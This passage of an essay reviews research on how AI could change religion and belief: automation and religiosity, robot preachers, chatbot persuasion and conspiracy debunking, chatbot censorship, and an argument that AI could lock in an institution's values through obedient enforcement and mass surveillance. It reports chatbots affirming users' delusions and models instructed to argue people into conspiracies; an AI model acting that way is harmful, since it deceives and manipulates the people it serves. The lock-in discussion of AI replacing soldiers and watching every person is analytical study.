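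## What AI would do to security and the need for belief

If rising security explains part of religion's decline, AI's effect on religion will depend partly on whether it makes people feel safer. AI might also take over some of religion's uses directly. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) point out that people have long turned to religion for practical help, such as predicting the weather or curing an illness. Older technology gave people other ways to do these things without ending religion, but many people think that AI, like God, can go beyond the limits of nature. Jackson and colleagues therefore expected robots and AI to weaken religion even where people had not become richer.

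### Robots, programming jobs and belief in God

To test this, they first compared the number of industrial robots in each of 68 countries between 2006 and 2019 with the share of people who told Gallup that religion was an important part of their daily life. Countries with more robots were less religious and lost religion faster. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade where the number of robots was one standard deviation above the mean, and hardly changed where it was one standard deviation below. These figures control for income, population, mobile phones, electricity and attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion, though data on attitudes were available for only 49 of the countries.

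Many of the countries with the most robots, such as Japan, Germany and the United States, became safe and rich long ago. If childhood conditions shape belief, religion would have declined there between 2006 and 2019 even without robots, as older, more religious people died. This effect depends on how safe life was decades earlier, so controlling for current income doesn't remove it. Most people never see an industrial robot, and the link between robots and religious decline was much the same when Jackson and colleagues counted only mining robots. The number of robots may simply reflect how long a country has been industrialised.

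The pattern within the United States was similar. In 110 metropolitan areas between 2008 and 2016, the importance of religion fell by about 3% per decade where robot numbers grew quickly, and showed no clear change where they grew slowly. Jackson and colleagues controlled for income, unemployment, population and how often people moved house. They didn't control for age or education, which could matter if cities with modernising factories also attract young graduates.

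They then studied individuals, using a survey that followed 69,021 New Zealanders from 2009 to 2020. They measured exposure to AI by how important programming was in each person's occupation. People whose jobs were one standard deviation above average on this measure were "45% less likely" to believe in God. Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle*, a summary from Jackson's university, repeats this figure, but it refers to the odds of believing rather than the probability. If half of the people in average jobs believe, odds 45% lower mean that about 35% of people in the more exposed jobs do.

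Programming may also attract people who would not have been religious anyway. Jackson and colleagues addressed this by comparing people with themselves over time, using the 5,542 who had answered at least six surveys. When a person's job involved more programming than usual, the odds that they believed in God were only about 2% lower. Most of the gap between programmers and everyone else therefore probably comes from who becomes a programmer. In another analysis, the job a person held two surveys earlier predicted unbelief better than their current job did. Jackson and colleagues think AI may have a lasting effect on belief, but a lasting trait that draws people to programming would produce the same result.

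Researchers surveyed 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer that was introducing AI, twice, a week apart. Those who used AI more at work reported less religious feeling and practice in the second survey, with a correlation of −0.24. The link weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for how religious people had been in the first survey. But the two surveys asked different questions about religion, so they don't show that anyone's faith declined during that week.

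An experiment randomly assigned half of its 1,371 participants to read about advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, and half to read about science, such as photosynthesis. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much the texts strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group's ratings were 0.71 points lower on average, and the gap was 1.05 points among religious participants. Because assignment was random, unbelievers seeking out AI can't explain the gap. But the science texts may have raised the ratings while the AI texts did nothing, since a believer may see God's design in photosynthesis and not in a chatbot. Every participant read about one subject or the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI weakened anyone's faith.

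Religious people may also avoid AI. *God or the machine* (2026) surveyed 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans and found that more religious people tended to view AI more negatively. This could keep devout people out of programming and slow the spread of automation in devout places. The correlations that Jackson and colleagues found would then appear even if AI had changed nobody's beliefs.

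The data on countries, cities and New Zealanders all end by 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Factory robots and programming jobs are poor proxies for a system that can discuss a sick child's symptoms or a failing marriage with anyone who has a phone. The research is tentative early evidence that automation weakens religion, but its estimates are a weak guide to how much today's AI will do so.

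### Why robots make poor preachers

Three of the same researchers, with two others, also studied what happens when a machine does the work of a priest. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) describes a first study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. An android called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, preaches in one building there, and human priests preach in another. The researchers paid 398 departing visitors 1,000 yen each to answer a survey and let them donate any of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the human preacher, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar.

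The two groups differed from the start, with 62% of the human preacher's audience believing in a god and only 39% of Mindar's. The gap in donations remained when the researchers allowed for this. It was large among visitors who thought human preachers highly credible and close to zero among those who didn't.

In a study at a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot preached on some days and a human on others, chosen at random, with the same sermon each time. The 239 visitors rated the robot more than a point less credible than the human on a five-point scale. When the temple used the robot, they also thought the temple itself less credible, and their donations were about a quarter smaller. This is better evidence than the Kyoto study, but the researchers randomised days rather than visitors, and over only two weeks a couple of unusual days could have affected the result.

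In an online experiment, 274 people, most of them Christians, read the same sermon and were told that either a preacher or an AI program had written it. On a ten-point scale, they rated the AI author's credibility at 4.4 and the preacher's at 7.6. Those who believed that AI had written the sermon also expected to feel less committed, by one point out of ten, to their church and their faith if they heard it at a service.

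These results fit Henrich's idea that people judge sincerity by sacrifice. A monk's celibacy persuades people because they assume he feels the loss. A robot can't give up marriage, food or money, because it doesn't want them, and most people don't think it believes what it preaches. Its sermon is therefore no evidence that anyone holds the faith. The effect depends on how people see the machine, so it could weaken if many came to think that AI systems have feelings and can suffer losses.

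The loss of credibility in the online experiment also came entirely from the label, since one of the researchers had written the sermon in both cases. A preacher who reads out an AI-written sermon without saying so would lose no credibility until someone found out. Churches could therefore use AI to write and translate, but they would still need people whose lives show that they believe.

### Asking a chatbot for moral advice

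Unlike a sermon, advice can be useful even if the adviser believes nothing. Jackson and colleagues noted in their automation study that people generally dislike machines making moral decisions, so religion might survive as a source of moral guidance. Religious leaders have also been wary. When Catholic.com launched an AI "priest", a backlash led it to remove the clerical title within two days.

Yet religious Americans seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 348 people in March 2025 and 347 in September 2025 about how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot. The correlation between religious practice and seeking advice was 0.31 in the first sample and 0.33 in the second, and it held after controlling for age, education, income, social status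 and politics.

The main reason seems to be that religious people seek more advice in general. How often people consulted 13 other, nonreligious sources accounted for about 81% of the link in the first sample and 66% in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that religious life gets people into the habit of seeking moral advice. Religious people were also more likely to see chatbots as a moral authority. The link was stronger among people who had better access to other advisers, so religious people don't seem to turn to chatbots for lack of anyone else to ask.

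Zheng and colleagues recruited participants from Prolific, an opt-in panel, balanced the sample by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and removed people who failed attention checks. But a careless respondent who gave high answers to everything would appear to pray, consult a chatbot and consult everyone else often. That would produce the same correlations, and a few dozen such people could matter in samples this small.

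The survey also doesn't show whether chatbots replace other sources of advice or comfort. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may still take it to her priest. If she stops, she will have one less reason to go to church, and her children will see her go less often. A chatbot could also comfort people who might otherwise have prayed, at any hour and in private, which would reduce the demand for religion without making anyone's life safer.

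### If AI brings shared abundance

If advanced AI makes food, medicine and housing cheap, and governments make sure everyone gets them, Norris and Inglehart's theory implies that fewer people would need the reassurance of religion. If Molteni is right that security matters only up to a threshold, most of the effect would come in countries where life is still dangerous. More wealth would hardly change religion in Denmark, but far fewer child deaths in Niger could start a religious decline there that continues for generations.

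Religious belief would decline slowly under this theory, because security in childhood matters most and for decades most adults would have grown up in danger. The mechanism Jackson and colleagues propose would work faster, because people can stop praying for a cure as soon as they trust the AI that diagnoses the illness.

Past increases in security give little support to the idea that greater security from AI would weaken religious belief. Louisa Roberts analyzed international values surveys from 1989 to 2020 and found that countries where average security, education and city living increased did not become less religious as a result, at least in the short or medium term (PsyPost, *Modern social conditions are not the cause of decrease in religiosity*). Security could still have a slow effect through childhood, but that effect did not appear in this test either.

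Countries that became safer have mostly also kept children in school longer, which, on the Canadian evidence, makes people less religious. Lang and colleagues treated education as a separate route to unbelief and adjusted for it, so that they would not credit its effect to security. With advanced AI, a population could become safe without the extra schooling, because there would be little economic reason to study for long if machines did almost every job as well and as cheaply as people.

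Oil wealth may be the nearest thing today to AI abundance, because it gives a state a large income that doesn't depend on most people's work. In the Gallup surveys that Jackson and colleagues used, more than nine in ten people in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates called religion important in their daily lives. Religion has declined less than the theory predicts in Muslim countries generally, and these four governments promote Islam. Still, the four countries show that wealth that doesn't come from people's work can coexist with near-universal belief.

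People feel secure only if they expect their good fortune to last. Workers can protect themselves by threatening to strike or to leave for another employer. People who live on payments from a government, or from the few companies that own the AI, have no such protection, so they could be well fed and still worry that the payments will stop.

Even with shared abundance, people would still have some needs that religion meets. Bereavement makes people slightly more religious, and better medicine could postpone it but probably not end it. Many people get their friends, status and sense of purpose from work. If they no longer had jobs, a congregation could offer these things, but so could a secular group such as a sports club.

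### If AI brings job loss or fear

Abundance may also reach only a few people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers. Economists dispute how much of this decline AI caused, because American interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, cut their hiring after a pandemic boom. The decline is a warning for people starting certain careers, but it doesn't show that most workers will lose their income.

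Even severe job losses might have little effect on the faith of the young people who suffer them. Lang and colleagues found no link between young Americans' own income and whether they later believed. Unemployment could still affect young people's faith indirectly if those without work stay longer with their parents and keep going to the family's church. For the security theory, job losses among parents in their thirties and forties would matter more. European adults whose parents were out of work when they were 14 are more religious, so a wave of unemployment among parents could make their children more religious twenty years later.

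The effect would also depend on what help people could get. In a country with weak public support and active congregations, workers who lost their jobs to AI might turn to those congregations for help, as Indonesian families did in the late 1990s. In Sweden, the state would replace much of the income such workers lost, and few of them would know a congregation to turn to. Storm found that British people did not become more religious when their income fell, which suggests that a loss of income alone won't bring secular people back to church.

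Concentrated wealth seems less likely than poverty to revive religion, since religion declined in the United States while incomes became less equal. If AI made a few people very rich and left everyone else about as safe as before, religion might hardly change.

It is harder to judge how fear of a catastrophe caused by AI would affect religiosity, because the research covers disasters that happened. An AI disaster would probably be unfamiliar and sudden, so it might make people more religious for a while, as earthquakes have. Worry about a disaster that hasn't happened has a weaker effect, and people can worry for years without changing their habits. *God or the machine* reports a link between religiosity and anxiety about AI, but this doesn't settle the question, since anxious people may become religious or religious people may become anxious.

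### What each path would do to a liberal code

Some beliefs appeal to people for reasons other than reassurance. A liberal code of individual rights, such as free speech and equality before the law, doesn't promise that things will turn out well. If Inglehart is right that people who grow up secure care more about freedom, shared abundance would strengthen such a code while weakening religion. Where the code was already dominant, it could become very hard to dislodge.

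Suppose that 80% of people who grow up secure support the code, compared with 40% of those who grow up insecure, and that adults are spread evenly across a sixty-year age range. If AI caused a crisis and everyone born in a ten-year period grew up insecure, support would eventually fall from 80% to about 73%. If the period lasted thirty years, support would fall to 60%. A code with this much support could survive a long depression, because most adults would have grown up before or after it.

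This calculation assumes that adults never change their minds, but if Zhirkov and Inglehart are right, the insecurity of the interwar years turned millions of German adults to Nazism. If AI left many people without work or afraid for their lives, they might support a leader or movement that promised protection, and they might care less about the rights of people it blamed. In countries where few people have religious habits, such a movement would have less competition from churches.

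Security may not produce liberal values at all. Ruck and colleagues found that tolerance predicted later economic growth. If tolerance mostly comes first, wealth from AI would not bring it to societies that lack it. The Gulf states, which became rich without becoming liberal, also suggest this. Security might help preserve liberal values where they already exist without spreading them elsewhere.

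Even there, security could weaken the code. Where nobody threatens free speech, people seldom have to risk a job or a friendship to defend it. Children seem to learn religious values by watching what adults sacrifice for them. If they learn secular values the same way, they would grow up hearing that free speech matters but seeing little sign that anyone means it, even if almost everyone still supported it in surveys. Nobody has tested whether liberal values depend on such sacrifices. They may not, because people experience the benefits of freedom directly and don't have to take them on trust.

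## What AI would do to contact and competition between beliefs

AI could also change how much contact people have with rival beliefs. Berger thought such contact made people less certain of their own beliefs. A chatbot can make the case for almost any belief to anyone with a phone for very little money, so someone in a remote village could hear as many opinions as someone in a large city. But a few companies run the chatbots that most people use, and governments can tell those companies what their products may say, so AI could also leave people with less exposure to other beliefs than they have now.

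### Arguments that change minds

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether an AI's arguments can change beliefs because, according to one influential idea, people hold them to satisfy psychological needs, so evidence should have little effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory they held. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, which offered evidence against that particular theory. The others talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% among those who had discussed their theory, and the effect lasted at least two months.

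In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about errors in it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

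Later experiments, several of them by the same researchers, found similar effects on beliefs that are closer to people's identity. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who thought fraud had tainted the 2020 American election. Talking to a chatbot reduced their confidence in this belief more than reading that it was wrong did, and the effect was largest among the firmest believers. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also found a reduction in belief in ideas that have circulated for centuries.

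A chatbot can also argue against a conspiracy theory that is only days old, when there is little evidence to cite. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans soon after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found some sign that people who came to doubt a theory about Kirk were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories a month later.

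The chatbot's persuasive effect seems to come from facts rather than charm. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the effect changed little when researchers halved the length of the chatbot's replies, told people that it was trying to persuade them, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the effect also held when people thought the AI was human.

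The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model could raise or lower belief, depending on the researchers' instructions, but it became much worse at raising belief when they told it to use only accurate information.

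### Better than champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of chatbots and skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. All the human persuaders except the ordinary members of the public were competing for a £1,000 prize.

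| Human persuader | Change in agreement, in points | Change produced by AI in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 12.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 13.8 |

The changes are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something neutral. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching didn't clearly improve their results.

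The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether chatbots leave people better informed therefore depends mainly on the companies that build them.

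Most of the change wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. If the remaining effects of each conversation added up, moving someone by 50 points would take about 26 conversations on the same subject, but nobody knows whether they do. People would also have to keep choosing to have these conversations, which is less likely when no researcher is paying them.

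None of these experiments tested religious belief, so the results may not carry over to it. The chatbots relied on facts, and facts can't settle whether God answers prayers. A neighbour can also weaken someone's faith by living well without it, which a chatbot can't do. A chatbot's arguments probably matter most to people who are already unsure, and on questions that evidence can help answer, such as when a scripture was written.

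### Whose views the chatbots spread

Cheap arguments could help unpopular beliefs in particular. A belief that few people hold usually has few people to speak for it. If chatbots presented every belief equally well to everyone, a group's size would stop mattering, and the exponent *a* in Abrams and colleagues' model of competing groups would be 0. The equation then becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *c*(*u* − *x*),

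so the share of believers *x* settles at the belief's attraction *u*. A belief with an attraction of 0.3 would end up with 30% of the population whether it started with 95% or 1%. If chatbots mostly repeated what the majority already thinks, *a* would rise above 1, where a large enough majority can sustain an unattractive belief. AI could therefore make a dominant value system much easier to dislodge or much harder, depending on whose views the chatbots spread.

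Small groups can afford to build persuasive chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They trained a second model to predict which of a chatbot's possible replies would persuade best, then used it to pick each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model from 2024. A group promoting a radical religion could do the same without an AI company's permission.

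Tailoring arguments to each person's opinions and background added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use plenty of facts raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. In a 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% without it.

### When chatbots repeat what people tell them

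Models from different companies often give similar answers to open questions. In 2025 the computer scientist Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver", probably because companies train their models on much of the same public text. But models that produce similar metaphors may still disagree about God or justice.

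Qiu, He and colleagues worry in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that chatbots could also make people's opinions more alike. Companies train a model partly on what users write and prefer. The model repeats those views to users, who take them as independent confirmation and grow more confident. Companies then train the next version on what these more confident users write and prefer.

In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, while the AI combines the estimates of all the users. Neither allows for having heard its own opinion before. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. With *N* − 1 users, the group settles on a false answer if

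(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the factor by which an opinion's total weight across all users changes on each round trip to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, so after ten round trips an early mistake has nearly seven times its original weight, and new measurements can't outweigh it. With both weights at 0.09, it is 0.81, so an early mistake loses weight and the users find the right answer.

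The condition seems easy to meet only because the model assumes that the AI grows more confident as it hears from more people. If the AI instead gave each of the 100 users a hundredth of the weight, it would be no more confident than a typical user. The left side would then equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if users trusted the AI more than their own judgement. The model also assumes that there is only one AI and that users never talk to each other. Friends who disagreed, or a second AI trained on other people, could interrupt the loop.

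Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an internet debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported the summary back. On all four topics, which included whether a shrinking population is good for the young, the group ended up close to one extreme. But copies of one model, told to learn from an authority, are probably more likely to agree than a hundred different people.

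Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' own messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards each time the site switched to one of three new versions. When they followed the 1% of people who used the site most, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

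Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why variety drops when a new version arrives. People may have used the new versions for different things. The messages also show what people asked about, which is a poor guide to what they believe. The loop is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it narrowing the beliefs of a real population.

Companies could also train a separate model for each user, but Qiu and colleagues argue that this would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A chatbot that agreed with its user's beliefs would provide support that people used to need a community for. Berger's captive Crusader could have talked to one that affirmed his faith. Such chatbots could help small religions survive and also protect members of a dominant one from doubt.

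### What governments let chatbots say

Governments have begun to influence these answers directly. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that threatens the state. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing compliance, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a second set that covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Companies therefore have to train their chatbots to give acceptable answers about politics, because a chatbot that avoided the subject altogether would fail the test. When the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025, reporters soon found that its chatbot would not discuss the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

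Democratic governments can also influence AI companies through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and his officials decide what counts as neutral. The order doesn't stop companies from selling other models to the public. This control is much weaker than China's, but a company that wants government contracts may find it simplest to adjust the model that everyone uses.

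A censored chatbot can also give a fluent answer that leaves out the other side, and the user may never suspect it. Someone who finds a website blocked at least knows that there is something to look for.

### Free access that students didn't use

Censorship works partly because people don't look for what it hides. Chen and Yang (2019) showed this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, a study of university students in Beijing. According to a 2018 draft, they randomly selected some of 1,800 students to receive 18 months of free access to software that could get past the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites in China. Nearly half of the students given access never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on the blocked news sites.

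For four months, some of the students with the software could also earn a few dollars by correctly answering questions about current events that foreign news sites covered, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). They kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. Around the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which the Chinese press hardly mentioned, they spent about 9 minutes on the *New York Times* website, compared with 2 minutes for students who only had the software.

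Reading uncensored news made the students more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and more likely to plan to leave for graduate school abroad. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these outcomes combined, and the median student who had both software and encouragement rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th. About 23% of the students who had started reading foreign news then paid to keep their access.

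News of censored events did not spread far among students. When a student knew about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang estimated that free software for bypassing censorship would leave most students uninformed even if many more of them had it. They also estimated that if every student were encouraged to read foreign news as well, enough would start reading for the news to reach nearly everyone. The students attended two elite universities, and Chinese people with less education or less English might be even less interested in foreign news.

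AI could make people who aren't looking for other views more or less likely to encounter them. A chatbot could work like the encouragement if it mentioned a rival account when someone asked about history for a school essay, and it could also translate foreign sources. But David Yang thinks many Chinese people feel the domestic internet already suits their needs. A chatbot that helps with homework, recipes and medical worries but avoids awkward subjects would give them even less reason to look elsewhere.

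### New religions written by machines

AI also makes it easier to start a religion, or at least to write its texts. Founders once needed years to produce scriptures, hymns and answers to objections, which a language model can now draft in dozens of languages in an afternoon. Under religious market theory, making it easier to start a religion should lead to more churches and more believers.

Movements centred on AI itself have so far attracted press attention but few members. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to develop and worship an AI god. The church became publicly known in 2017. He closed it a few years later and gave its roughly $175,000 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, but said in 2023 that he was reviving it. In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for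 such programs, wrote scriptures for a mock religion called Crustafarianism within days of the site's launch. Its members were AI agents, and people may have prompted much of what they did.

The closest thing to real devotion has come from private conversations. In 2025 reporters interviewed people whose partners or relatives had come to believe that ChatGPT was a divine being or had chosen them for a mission. Some users with similar beliefs found each other on internet forums. The beliefs seem to have grown out of long conversations in which the chatbot went along with them, and it isn't clear how many would have lasted if the chatbot's behaviour had changed.

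A new religion needs people who will make sacrifices for it, and they have probably always been scarcer than scriptures. AI may therefore produce many doctrines but few lasting churches. That could still weaken a dominant religion, since greater religious diversity in American counties was followed by lower participation.

New movements may also depend on a handful of AI companies. If a company decides that its model will not write for a group, or will add a warning to everything it writes for them, the group has to find another model or do the work itself. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies could gain this kind of power even if everyone had equal access to the best models, because the companies choose which positions a model will argue for.

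### What decides whether contact widens

The number of AI companies matters less than whether their answers are independent. Many Chinese companies make chatbots and compete fiercely, but all of them must follow the same rules on politics. A country with only one chatbot could, in principle, have more contact between beliefs if that chatbot explained the main rival views whenever someone asked a contested question. But the owner, or a government pressuring the owner, could end this for the whole country with a single change.

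People are partly protected if they can switch chatbots. Models that anyone can download are the strongest protection, because no company or government can easily alter a copy on someone's computer. But running one takes some skill and interest, as getting past the Great Firewall does. Chen and Yang cite an estimate that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly pay to get past it. Switching is also harder if a chatbot has years of personal history that a new one would lack.

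Competition between companies could also reduce contact between beliefs. If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, companies will make chatbots to suit each group, as churches in a free market suit different kinds of believers. Society would then contain many beliefs, but each person would hear mostly their own. What people want to hear may therefore matter more than the number of companies. The Beijing students did come to want foreign news, but only after someone gave them a reason to try it.

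## What AI would do to generational change and enforcement

A society's beliefs change even without new arguments, as older people die and younger people who think differently replace them. An enforced creed can fall much faster when soldiers and officials stop defending it. Advanced AI might slow generational change by helping people live longer, and it might keep a creed in force by doing the work of soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse.

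Some researchers think this could lead to value lock-in, in which the values of powerful actors become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen values for at least millions of years. They say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

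### Four things that end regimes

Finnveden and colleagues describe four overlapping reasons why governments have not lasted, and argue that AI could weaken all of them.

| What has ended or changed regimes | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese rule softened after Stalin and Mao died | Medicine might stop ageing, and AI systems don't age |
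| New technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Change slows once people have invented nearly everything |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

Foreigners can also weaken a creed just by being better off, as Caplan argued about Soviet communism. He expects totalitarian rule to be far more stable if no freer country is left to compare it with, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A world government would therefore remove a source of doubt as well as a military threat. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that one has been technically feasible only for a short time, so its absence is weak evidence about the future.

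A new technology could still change what ordinary people believe long before there is nothing left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that this would matter little if one coalition were already so strong that no new technology could let a weaker group overtake it.

### Making values permanent

If the founders of a dominant institution try to preserve a moral code by writing it down, later readers will have to guess how it applies to new situations, just as nobody can now ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. The founders could instead train an AI system on the code and question it about difficult cases until its answers satisfied them. They could then store the system without loss, because computers can correct errors by keeping several copies of a file and restoring whatever most of them contain. Keeping copies on different continents would protect the system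 from any local disaster.

But an AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns could gradually change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that when the institution faces a difficult question, it could start a fresh copy of the original stored system, tell it what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. The way someone summarises the facts can slant the answer, so the institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss the question. Fresh copies could also supervise the AI systems doing everyday work, and the institution would test those systems often and reset them whenever their tasks allowed.

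Majority votes among copies of an AI would help against random changes. If each copy has a 1% chance of having drifted on some question, and the copies drift independently, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 1 in 100,000 with five copies and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. But if the copies would all drift together because the same argument misleads them, the chance stays at 1% however many vote.

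Finnveden and colleagues accept that some information might change all copies of an AI system in the same way. They suggest a very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such information, or even stop philosophical and technological progress. Religious minorities use a mild version of the first method when they limit their children's contact with outsiders.

The institution would also have to withstand resistance from its own population. AI systems could do every job it depended on, including policing, fighting and generating power, so a strike would do it no serious harm. In the extreme case, one AI system could watch each person at all times. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that renting computing power at least roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. A hundredfold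 fall in price, which is within the range they give for past decades, would bring this below $900. They doubt that this much surveillance would be necessary, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

### What the argument assumes

All of this assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. It also requires a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a simpler version would be enough for lock-in, because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods, avoid AI much more capable than people, and ban competing systems. They expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if people keep building more capable AI without ever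 solving the alignment problem.

They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up economic growth and new technology to avoid situations its founders had not considered. They think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all internal causes of drift, though they can't rule out every cause. They also say that people with very different values might reach similar conclusions if they reflected for long enough, in which case an institution could preserve other values only by refusing to reflect.

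### Worship without belief

Even if the argument is right, an institution could preserve its rules without preserving anyone's belief in them. Finnveden and colleagues use making sure that people pay reverence to a particular religion as an example of a goal. AI systems could enforce weekly worship for a thousand years in a country where nobody believed. Measured by attendance, that country would be one of the most religious in history. Compulsion might even speed the loss of belief, because children would find it harder to tell whether their parents were sincere.

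Regimes that enforce a creed have so far depended on people who could lose the will to use force, as the Soviet collapse showed. If AI systems did the essential work and used force whenever ordered, such a regime would survive even if everyone openly opposed it.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution would have little reason to censor ideas. People might then be free to mock the official creed but unable to change what it required of them.

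### Watching for hidden disbelief

Most rulers today do need people, and preference falsification misleads rulers as well as disbelievers' neighbours, as it misled the Soviet officials behind the 1937 census. AI could give rulers a much better idea of what people privately think, because it can cheaply analyse their messages, purchases and questions to chatbots. Rulers would then know how many people disbelieved, while each disbeliever still felt alone.

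This knowledge would help rulers stop a revolt before it spread. In Kuran's example of ten people, rulers who noticed that person 2 had become readier to protest could detain that person or offer a concession, and open dissent would stay at one person in ten. They could also relax an unpopular rule before anyone protested against it, so the official code might survive with some details changed.

Monitoring could also create dissent. Suppose 2% of people are disloyal and an AI system correctly identifies 95% of the disloyal and 95% of the loyal. It would flag 6.8% of the population, and about seven in ten of those people would be loyal. If the police questioned everyone flagged, many more people would have the kind of bad experience that moved person 2.

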